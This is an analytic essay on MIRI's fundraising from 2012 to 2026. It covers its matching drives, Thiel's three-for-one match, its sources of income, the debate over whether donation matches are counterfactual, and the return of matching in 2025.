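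Muehlhauser advised supporting whichever organisation the donor found more exciting. Someone asked whether he really believed that charitable giving should follow excitement. He answered that the world was too uncertain to tell where an extra dollar would do more good, and that people who give by emotion would give the most to whatever excited them. People who give by calculation, he said, would already have translated his advice into maximising expected utility. That is a little evasive, since Yudkowsky did have an estimate that favoured CFAR. The reader thanked Yudkowsky and gave $250 to the institute, finding it more motivating.

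Another reader asked whether the institute had no way to succeed without CFAR. Yudkowsky said he had backup plans, "but they tend to look a lot like 'Try founding CFAR again.'" He had spent years trying other ways to find money and researchers before LessWrong began to work.

### The summer 2013 challenge

The organisation, by then called MIRI, opened its summer drive on 8 July 2013. Jaan Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall and Alexei Andreev offered to match up to $200,000 in donations until 15 August, according to MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge* (2013). The appeal listed six "major new research papers", six strategic analyses and a second research workshop. Only three of the six papers appear on MIRI's later list of its technical papers for 2013, though a fourth, on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, is also mathematical. The other two were a survey of responses to AI risk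 and a study of the economics of an intelligence explosion.

MIRI had kept several of its promises from the winter. It had its new name and website, and the survey and one of three planned ebooks were out. The second ebook, a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, was out by December. The third, a collection of Yudkowsky's posts called *The Sequences*, did not appear until March 2015.

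In 2011, the institute had told donors that Yudkowsky would finish his new rationality books if its income merely held steady, but the books had since dropped out of its plans. When a LessWrong reader asked about them, Yudkowsky said that test readers had found the drafts unexciting. He suspected that his energy had gone into his Harry Potter fan fiction instead. MIRI had also briefly contracted two other writers to finish the books, without success.

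At 8:45pm on 15 August, the last evening of the drive, MIRI announced on Facebook that it was $555 short of its goal. Eight minutes later, Benjamin Hoffman gave exactly $555. That brought the total to $400,000 in the largest fundraiser in MIRI's history, according to its *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013).

One supporter was already giving $1,000 a month and seems to have intended to continue with or without the match. MIRI counted six months of those gifts towards it, which used up $6,000 of the sponsors' pool. MIRI offered the same to anyone who pledged to keep up a monthly donation for six months.

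But the rule did remove monthly donors' reason to wait for a match, because it counted six months of their gifts in advance. A reader who learned that the matches came every six months suggested that monthly donors save their money for the next one, or even take out a loan and give it all at once. Others were appalled at the idea of borrowing to donate, and one recalled that MIRI preferred monthly gifts because they made planning easier.

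MIRI (2013) waited about two weeks before posting the appeal on LessWrong, partly to find out whether donors were following the blog, the newsletter or the forum. One donor replied that he first heard of the drive on the blog, but the comments on LessWrong got him to give. MIRI delayed its LessWrong post again that winter to measure the effect on donations, according to a comment under *CFAR Winter 2013 Fundraiser* (2013). MIRI did not report a result in its review of the year's fundraising.

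### Thiel's three-for-one match

MIRI (2013) announced the winter drive on 2 December, with Peter Thiel as the only sponsor. He would add up to $250,000 by 15 January 2014, giving three dollars for each dollar from "new large donors" and one for each dollar from everyone else. New large donors were those who had given the organisation less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least $5,000.

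MIRI (2013) made the $5,000 easier to reach:

- Six months of pledged donations counted as a single gift, so $834 a month was enough.
- An employer's matching gift counted too. If a donor gave $2,500 and the employer added $2,500, Thiel would add $15,000, for a total of $20,000.
- A donor with a matching employer could combine the two and pledge $417 a month.

The match rate jumped at $5,000. A new donor who gave $4,900 would bring in $4,900 from Thiel, while one who gave $5,000 would bring in $15,000. This gave new donors a strong reason to give more, or to give sooner. One LessWrong donor, Yvain, wrote that because of the offer he had "borrowed from future-Yvain's expected contributions" to give $5,000. An existing large donor sent $10,000 without expecting the higher rate.

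Carl Shulman explained the thinking in a comment on GiveWell's blog. If a sponsor mainly wants to attract new donors, committed donors should not use up the matching money. Matching new large donors at a higher rate is a more direct way to attract them.

The higher rate also changes how much a drive raises. Let *a* be the money from ordinary gifts and *b* the money from new large donors. Thiel's pool runs out when *a* + 3*b* = $250,000. By then, donors have given *a* + *b*, or $250,000 − 2*b*, and the total with Thiel's money is $500,000 − 2*b*. The figures below are illustrative because MIRI did not publish the actual split.

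| Gifts from new large donors (*b*) | Ordinary gifts (*a*) | Donors give | Total with match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Ten gifts of $5,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $400,000 |
| All gifts, about $83,300 | None | $83,300 | $333,300 |

As more donors use the three-for-one offer, it takes less in total donations to exhaust the matching pool. This is a drawback only if ordinary donors would have exhausted the pool by themselves. MIRI did not expect them to, which was reasonable because donors had only just reached $200,000 in the summer.

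In a comment on the appeal that MIRI (2013) posted on LessWrong, one new large donor calculated that a $5,000 gift meant "a cool $20,000 for MIRI". That is right only if MIRI would not have received Thiel's $15,000 without this gift. It might have received the money anyway if other donors had given enough to claim the match, or if Thiel had donated it regardless. He had given the same sum, $250,000, in the year before GiveWell's 2011 interview, which is some reason to suspect that he would have donated regardless. Field experiments on matching ratios are a better guide to whether a higher match rate leads donors to give more.

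The drive was over by 26 December, three weeks early. It brought in ten new large donors, an unusually high number, according to MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013). Patrick LaVictoire, who made the final gift, joined the staff in March 2015.

Muehlhauser credited the early finish to the three-for-one offer. He was probably right, but partly because the higher rate used up the matching pool with less in donations. If all ten new large donors received that rate, their gifts came to at least $50,000, including any money from employers. Donors then needed to give no more than $150,000 in all to exhaust the pool, for a total of at most $400,000 with matching funds. The summer drive had raised that much with a smaller pool. The ten new donors are a better argument for Thiel's terms, provided that they kept giving.

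Once its own match was full, MIRI told donors to give to CFAR, which was running a matching drive of up to $150,000 until the end of January. CFAR had raised only about $8,000 when MIRI was close to its cap. In the comments on MIRI's appeal, one donor who usually gave only to MIRI said they had sent $1,000 to CFAR instead.

### Where the money came from in 2013

Gifts for a winter drive can arrive as late as February, so MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) covers March 2013 to February 2014.

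| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Other individual donors, with employers' matching gifts | $690,000 |
| Jed McCaleb, in the cryptocurrency XRP | $525,000 |
| Peter Thiel | $250,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 |
| Investling, in goods or services | $89,000 |
| Affinity credit card and similar schemes | $5,000 |
| Grants | $0 |

In the summer of 2011, the institute had planned to raise new income from grants and a branded credit card. Two and a half years later, the card and similar schemes brought in $5,000 a year, and grants had brought in nothing. MIRI had only begun applying for grants in late 2013, and several applications were still pending.

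MIRI put its growth over the previous year at about 75%, leaving out the Investling gift. Without that gift, the table adds up to $1.57 million, so the previous year's total must have been roughly $900,000. Without McCaleb's gift as well, growth falls to about 16%. Most of the increase therefore came from McCaleb, a new donor who had helped to create XRP. MIRI later called his gift a one-time outlier and said it had let the research program move ahead faster than planned.

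The $525,000 was the value of the XRP on the day he gave it. By late March 2014, MIRI had sold about a quarter of its holdings for $227,000, so the valuation was not inflated.

MIRI warned against reading much into comparisons with earlier years. Some supporters had bought Summit tickets instead of donating, so the 2012 donation figure understates their support. But that figure also includes gifts meant for CFAR, and some of those donors had since moved their giving to CFAR, as planned. Growth in support for MIRI's research alone could therefore have been higher or lower than 75%.

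McCaleb and Thiel together gave almost half of the total, excluding the Investling gift. That makes the ten new large donors more valuable than their share of the money suggests, because gifts of $5,000 are small enough to count in full towards the public support test.

MIRI also asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had found it and why they gave. Of about 35 who replied, 21 had come through Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or on Overcoming Bias, where he had blogged earlier, and four through his Harry Potter fan fiction, so about 70% had found MIRI through his writing. Nearly all gave partly because they thought the mission was highly important, and about half said they were excited about the technical research. The survey could not show how many people had stopped giving because of the new direction.

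The replies support what Yudkowsky had said about needing a community of rationalists to raise money. MIRI wrote that it was still very hard to win over donors without long prior exposure to ideas such as effective altruism or AI risk. It planned to send new contacts to those communities first and not push them to donate straight away. Its goal for the next year was $1.7 million, which it called a stretch.

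### The list of open problems

A promise to list the open problems in Friendly AI runs through all of these drives. Muehlhauser proposed a technical document listing them in April 2011, when he was a new intern, because people who became convinced that the subject mattered would ask what the research agenda was. The institute promised such a list in that summer's appeal, and clarifying the problems was the first goal in its August strategic plan. In December, the institute reported starting an outline as one of the year's accomplishments and included the document in its plans for 2012.

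By the following June, Muehlhauser had written an essay, *So You Want to Save the World*, that sorted the problems into safe designs, safe goals and strategy. One problem was how an AI could keep the same goals when its understanding of the world changed so much that the old goals no longer made sense. He called the list "very preliminary" and thought he had probably stated all the problems poorly.

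Muehlhauser set out what a proper version would take in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012). Yudkowsky would spend a month writing a series of posts, and then a team of about ten would spend several months turning them into an academic document. Muehlhauser estimated that this would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other researchers. He also thought the institute should keep much of the agenda secret, for the same reasons one might hide the DNA of an artificial supervirus. One reader was uncomfortable with this secrecy, which meant that even a finished list would show donors only part of the research they were funding.

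That July, Muehlhauser said the series should start in late August. In December the institute was still calling it forthcoming, though Yudkowsky had published twelve posts in a different series meant to lead up to it. The first two instalments were out by July 2013. In October, Yudkowsky said he needed to describe more problems as quickly as possible, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft", and by December he was doing so.

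When a LessWrong reader questioned the use of Facebook ("Also, Facebook, seriously?"), Muehlhauser answered that it was only the first step. He said Yudkowsky's time was the bottleneck, so Yudkowsky would explain each problem quickly and others would write it up properly. The first write-up had already appeared.

MIRI published the overview of its technical agenda in 2014, more than three years after first promising donors a list. In *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Soares and Fallenstein covered problems they considered tractable, uncrowded and impossible to leave to early versions of the AI itself. Neither was on the institute's staff when it made the promise.

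## 2014 and after: the last matching drives, the case against matching, and its return

### The summer 2014 challenge

After Thiel's three-for-one offer, MIRI (2014) went back to a one-for-one match for its summer drive. Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall offered to match gifts made by 15 August, up to $200,000. Gifts from 116 donors reached that limit, bringing the total to $400,000.

The average gift was about $1,700, but the money came in very unevenly. In the comments on MIRI's (2014) appeal on LessWrong, one reader complained that the drive wasn't even half complete with days to go. Another saw the progress bar jump from about $80,000 and 99 donors to about $190,000 and 104 donors. A few people, perhaps only one, had apparently given more than half of the money. If a large donor was waiting to fill whatever gap remained, the smaller gifts saved that donor money and brought MIRI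 nothing extra.

The appeal listed what MIRI had done since December. MIRI had hired Fallenstein and Soares and released five papers and book chapters, eleven technical reports and a short book, *Smarter Than Us*. It had also published 49 interviews with experts and started MIRIx, a program that supported eight independent research groups. The 2011 list had also included papers, along with Summits, a rationality camp and help for a philosopher with his article. Nearly all the items on the 2014 list concerned research, and most had a title that a donor could look up.

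The list is a better guide to how much work MIRI did than to how important it was. Seven of the eleven reports came out of a single workshop, and MIRI later called them "uncommonly short". Interviews were the most numerous item, but around the middle of the year MIRI gave them lower priority because they seemed to be yielding less and less. Still, at least one graduate student gave more than usual because the list met "my full set of internal demands".

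MIRI did not give a cost for any of its plans for new money. The December appeal did not mention three of them: tutorials on the research agenda, federal research funding, and a formal collaboration with the University of California, Berkeley. MIRIx, by contrast, had grown to 13 groups.

### The winter 2014 challenge and the year's goal

Thiel backed the winter drive too. According to a footnote in MIRI's *2014 Winter Matching Challenge* (2014), he pledged $150,000 unconditionally and another $100,000 if other donors matched it by 10 January. Eighty-three donors matched the $100,000 in time.

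This was more candid than the earlier appeals, because donors could see that most of Thiel's money was coming whether or not they gave. The total was again $250,000, which suggests that he had a yearly figure in mind for the institute and that only the conditions changed. It doesn't prove that he would have given the last $100,000 without a match.

In the *January 2015 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2015) thanked more than 80 donors for completing the challenge, "raising $200,000". MIRI clarified in its review of the year that this total includes Thiel's $100,000, so the other donors gave $100,000.

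In another footnote to the winter appeal, Muehlhauser wrote that some donors would want to know whether giving to MIRI did more good than giving elsewhere. He said a detailed comparison was beyond the scope of the announcement and offered to discuss it by phone. The institute had first invited donors five years earlier to fund a paper on AI risk as philanthropy.

MIRI aimed to raise $1.7 million in the year to March 2015. It raised $1,237,557 in calendar year 2014, almost half of it from the two matching drives, including sponsors' money. MIRI conceded that it had fallen far short of its goal, though an exact comparison is impossible because it had since switched to reporting by calendar year.

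MIRI said it had decided shortly after setting the goal to concentrate on recruiting, and that this was the right choice. But MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), published ten weeks after the goal, repeated the $1.7 million figure and still listed heavy fundraising among its three top priorities. Recruiting also fell short of plan. Muehlhauser judged that the research program had grown less than he wanted, mostly because MIRI had too few staff to launch new recruitment efforts.

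### Yudkowsky's essays become a book

The collection of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts was one of three ebooks the institute planned in the winter of 2012. The remaining work was mainly selecting, ordering and editing the posts. By June 2014 MIRI wanted the book partly as a recruiting tool, because the people who had contributed most to its research had read the posts and seemed to work better because of them.

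That summer MIRI told LessWrong readers that it aimed to release the book at the end of the year. It had settled on the title *Rationality, A to Z* after "substantial agonizing and market research". A reader replied that he had hoped for "from AI to Zombies". MIRI was still finishing the editing in December, and it released the book in March 2015 as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. Donors got the book after waiting more than two years, but they did not get the new rationality books that the institute had promised in 2011.

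### Soares gives up the match

In June 2015 Muehlhauser left for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, and Soares became executive director. On 1 July Soares announced in MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* that the summer drive would have no match. He wrote that most of MIRI's large donors were "happy to donate regardless of whether we raise matching funds". He also thought that matching drew attention to what small and large donors did for each other and away from the projects the money could pay for.

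In both of its 2014 appeals, MIRI had told donors that this was their chance to "double your impact". By Soares's account, that was mostly untrue. In the summer appeal, MIRI said that the more than $60,000 in matching funds and prizes it had won at Silicon Valley Gives, a one-day event, came from sources that "wouldn't have otherwise given to MIRI", but it did not say the same of Tallinn, Evans and Schwall.

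When the summer drive opened, Soares (2015) wrote in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* that the large donors who would normally supply matching funds were giving to the drive directly, as he had described. He did not say how much they gave, so some may have given less than they would have pledged to a match. His earlier description also covered only "most" large donors, so the earlier matches may have drawn in money from a few, such as Reinhart.

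### When a match adds nothing

Soares cited two critics of matching, GiveWell and the effective altruism writer Ben Kuhn. GiveWell had made its case in December 2011, in *Why you shouldn't let “donation matching” affect your giving*. It expected that a match would bring its recommended charities more money, and it knew of donors planning six-figure gifts who would almost certainly agree to call them matches. It objected that a charity can turn money it already expects into a match simply by asking. GiveWell advised donors to choose the best charity they could find and ignore whether anyone was matching.

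Jeff Kaufman, who writes about effective giving, illustrated the problem with an extreme example in which a foundation wants a charity to receive $5 million. The foundation offers to match gifts up to $2.5 million, but will make up any shortfall afterwards.

| Other donors give | Match | Later top-up | Charity receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | $3 million | $5 million |
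| $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| $4 million | $2.5 million | $0 | $6.5 million |

Until donors have given $2.5 million, each dollar they give saves the foundation a dollar and leaves the charity no better off. The foundation does pay the advertised match, but it pays less afterwards.

MIRI's sponsors were probably not this extreme. If they gave the same amount whatever others did, each small gift still added its own value.

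Even a match that brings a charity extra money can achieve little for the donor. In the winter of 2013–14, the foundation Good Ventures matched up to $5 million in gifts to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. Good Ventures apparently would not have given GiveDirectly that money otherwise, so each matched dollar brought the charity an extra dollar. But it would have kept any unclaimed money for later grants that it valued about as highly, so a donor who shared its priorities gained almost nothing by redirecting the money. Similarly, a donor who cares about AI risk gains less from a match if the sponsor would otherwise have given the money to a similar group than if he would have spent it on himself.

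GiveWell later began offering matches. By 2020 GiveWell was judging them mainly by whether the sponsor would otherwise have given to GiveWell or its recommended charities, on the basis of the sponsor's past giving and of conversations with them. Most of MIRI's regular sponsors would have failed a similar test, having supported the institute for years. Kaufman was unhappy even with this, and in *GiveWell Donation Matching* he objected that GiveWell vetted matches much less thoroughly than it vetted charities. He also thought it was rewarding funders for threatening to spend their money badly. (His wife sat on GiveWell's board, as he disclosed.)

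### What a match can still do

Kaufman had also partly defended matching in *Participating in Donation Matching*, where he described a match as a way for people to say they care about a cause and ask others to join them. He thought most donors enjoy giving alongside others and don't much mind whether the sponsor would have given the money anyway, but that a sponsor should answer honestly if asked.

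Soares granted some of this too, writing that matches seemed to excite donors and that the deadline gave them a sense of urgency. A sponsor's pledge may also reassure a stranger, since somebody with more at stake has looked at the charity and decided to give. Some people also give more, or at least sooner, as Yvain did in the winter of 2013.

These are good reasons to hold a drive with a well-known backer and a closing date, but they don't justify telling each donor that a gift counts double. Even when two people each give $1 only because the other does, and each can say that he caused $2 of giving, they gave only $2 together, so they can't both take credit for all of it. According to *Matching-donation fundraisers can be harmfully dishonest*, a 2016 post, both can claim credit for more than their own dollar only if both admit that the other's offer partly determined their own decision. The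 LessWrong reader who defended matching in the winter of 2010–11 was still right that such a bargain can leave both people better off.

MIRI's *Top Contributors* list adds "matching funds leveraged" to what each person gave. If the sponsors' totals include the same money, the list counts it twice.

### Whether matching raises more money

The best-known test of whether people give more when offered a match is a field experiment by the economists Dean Karlan and John List, *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007). They sent fundraising letters to about 50,000 past donors to a liberal US political nonprofit. A third of the donors, chosen at random, got an ordinary letter. The others got a letter that also offered a match of one, two or three dollars for each dollar they gave.

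With a match, 2.2% of people gave, compared with 1.8% without one. The money raised per letter rose by 19%, not counting the matching funds. A three-for-one match did no better than a one-for-one match.

If the same 19% applied to MIRI's summer 2014 drive, donors would have given about $168,000 without the match instead of $200,000. The match would have been worth about $32,000 to MIRI, provided the sponsors would have paid anyway. This estimate is rough, because LessWrong readers who already knew the institute may respond quite differently from people opening a letter. An experiment like this also can't easily distinguish extra gifts from gifts that would have come later.

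The result counts against Thiel's three-for-one rate, but less clearly against his $5,000 threshold, because Karlan and List's letters offered each person a single rate for gifts of any size.

In *Matched Fundraising* (2011), Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul tested something closer to what Soares did. They wrote to regular visitors of the Bavarian State Opera about a charitable project with a large lead donor. Visitors gave the most when the letter only announced the lead donor's gift, and gave less of their own money when it offered that gift as a match. A charity whose sponsors will pay regardless may therefore do better by announcing their gifts than by making them conditional.

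### The 2015 drive without a match

In place of a match, Soares set five funding targets, from $250,000 to $6 million, and explained what MIRI could do at each. At $250,000 it could continue all its current work and add one to three researchers. At $500,000 it could expand to ten core researchers over the year, and at $6 million it could start a second research team with a different approach. These targets gave donors much more information than the two funding levels in the 2011 strategic plan.

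The drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors. According to MIRI (2015), this beat its previous record by more than $200,000, and many more people than before gave between $5,000 and $50,000.

The comparison with earlier drives is fairer than it looks, because both the old record of about $400,000 and the 2015 total include the sponsors' money. But the matched drives stopped counting at their caps, and the 2015 drive had no cap. It also came in an exceptional year for AI safety. In January, researchers met in Puerto Rico to discuss long-term risks from AI, and Elon Musk then put $10 million into a grants program for the field. The drive shows that MIRI could raise a lot of money without a match, but it doesn't show that dropping the match caused MIRI to raise more.

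MIRI's 2016 drive raised $589,248 from 251 donors, short of its $750,000 goal, though later gifts made up the difference.

Matching did not disappear entirely. MIRI's winter 2015 drive again had no match of its own, but during it a poker player known as Ferruell matched gifts made through the charity Raising for Effective Giving, up to $50,000. MIRI later reached its $300,000 cap in a $2 million matching challenge (MIRI 2017) and announced another match by four professional poker players (MIRI 2018). MIRI had not asked its regular supporters to hold money back for these matches, so the matches may well have brought in more new money than those of 2010–2014.

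### The match returns in 2025

MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. By 2025 it was spending about $7.1 million a year and had turned from technical research to warning the public and governments about superintelligence. It set a target of $6 million by 31 December, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match the first $1.6 million of gifts one for one (MIRI 2025). The matching money came from Tallinn, the fund's only funder in that round, who had first sponsored a match for the institute in 2010.

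MIRI said it would receive the grant only to the extent that donors matched it. This condition was much firmer than the one in 2014, and unclaimed money would go back to Tallinn. The rules in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* support this, but they also show why it is hard to say how "counterfactual" such a match is. The fund gives extra weight to charities that ask for some of their money as a match. Asking may therefore get a charity a larger offer, but it might well have received an ordinary grant without asking. Someone who worked part-time for the fund called the match "pretty counterfactual". He guessed that MIRI would have got less without asking for one, "but not a lot less".

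The rules also count gifts that donors had promised before the match, and gifts from people who had never heard of it. This weakens the fund's claim to have attracted the outside money. But it makes no difference to a donor deciding in December. If the drive was going to fall short, that donor's gift would still release Tallinn's matching money.

For most of the drive, that looked likely. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that donors had given $514,853 before 25 December. They gave another $1,287,584 in the last week, including $582,427 on the final day. Some donors may have rushed to secure the match, but Americans also have to give by 31 December to deduct a gift from that year's taxes.

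The final count was $1,802,437 from about 350 donors, 195 of them new. That was about $200,000 more than the match required, so MIRI would still have received all of Tallinn's money if any one of the smaller gifts had been missing, but not if most of them had been. Donors could not have known this at the time, and even in January MIRI's count was only just over $1.6 million.

With the match, the drive raised $3.4 million, a record for MIRI but only 57% of its target. MIRI gives the exact total as $3,402,437 in one place and $3,409,437 in another. The second figure is probably not a misprint, because it equals what donors gave plus $1,607,000, the full amount listed for MIRI in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fund listed $215,000 of that as an early "speculation grant" and only $1,392,000 as a matching pledge. The fund also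 made some early grants conditional on matching, so MIRI may still have been right to call the whole sum a match.

In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal. MIRI put the gap at about $2.8 million at the time. The donor looks a lot like the foundation in Kaufman's example, since if others had given $500,000 more in December, the donor might have given $500,000 less. But MIRI says the donor approached it only after the drive, so it had not hidden a promised top-up from anyone.

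Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million, almost three times what the drive had raised. MIRI said its reserves had roughly tripled and it was in a very strong position for the next few years. In early December 2026, the newest posts on MIRI's blog had no appeal for a winter drive.
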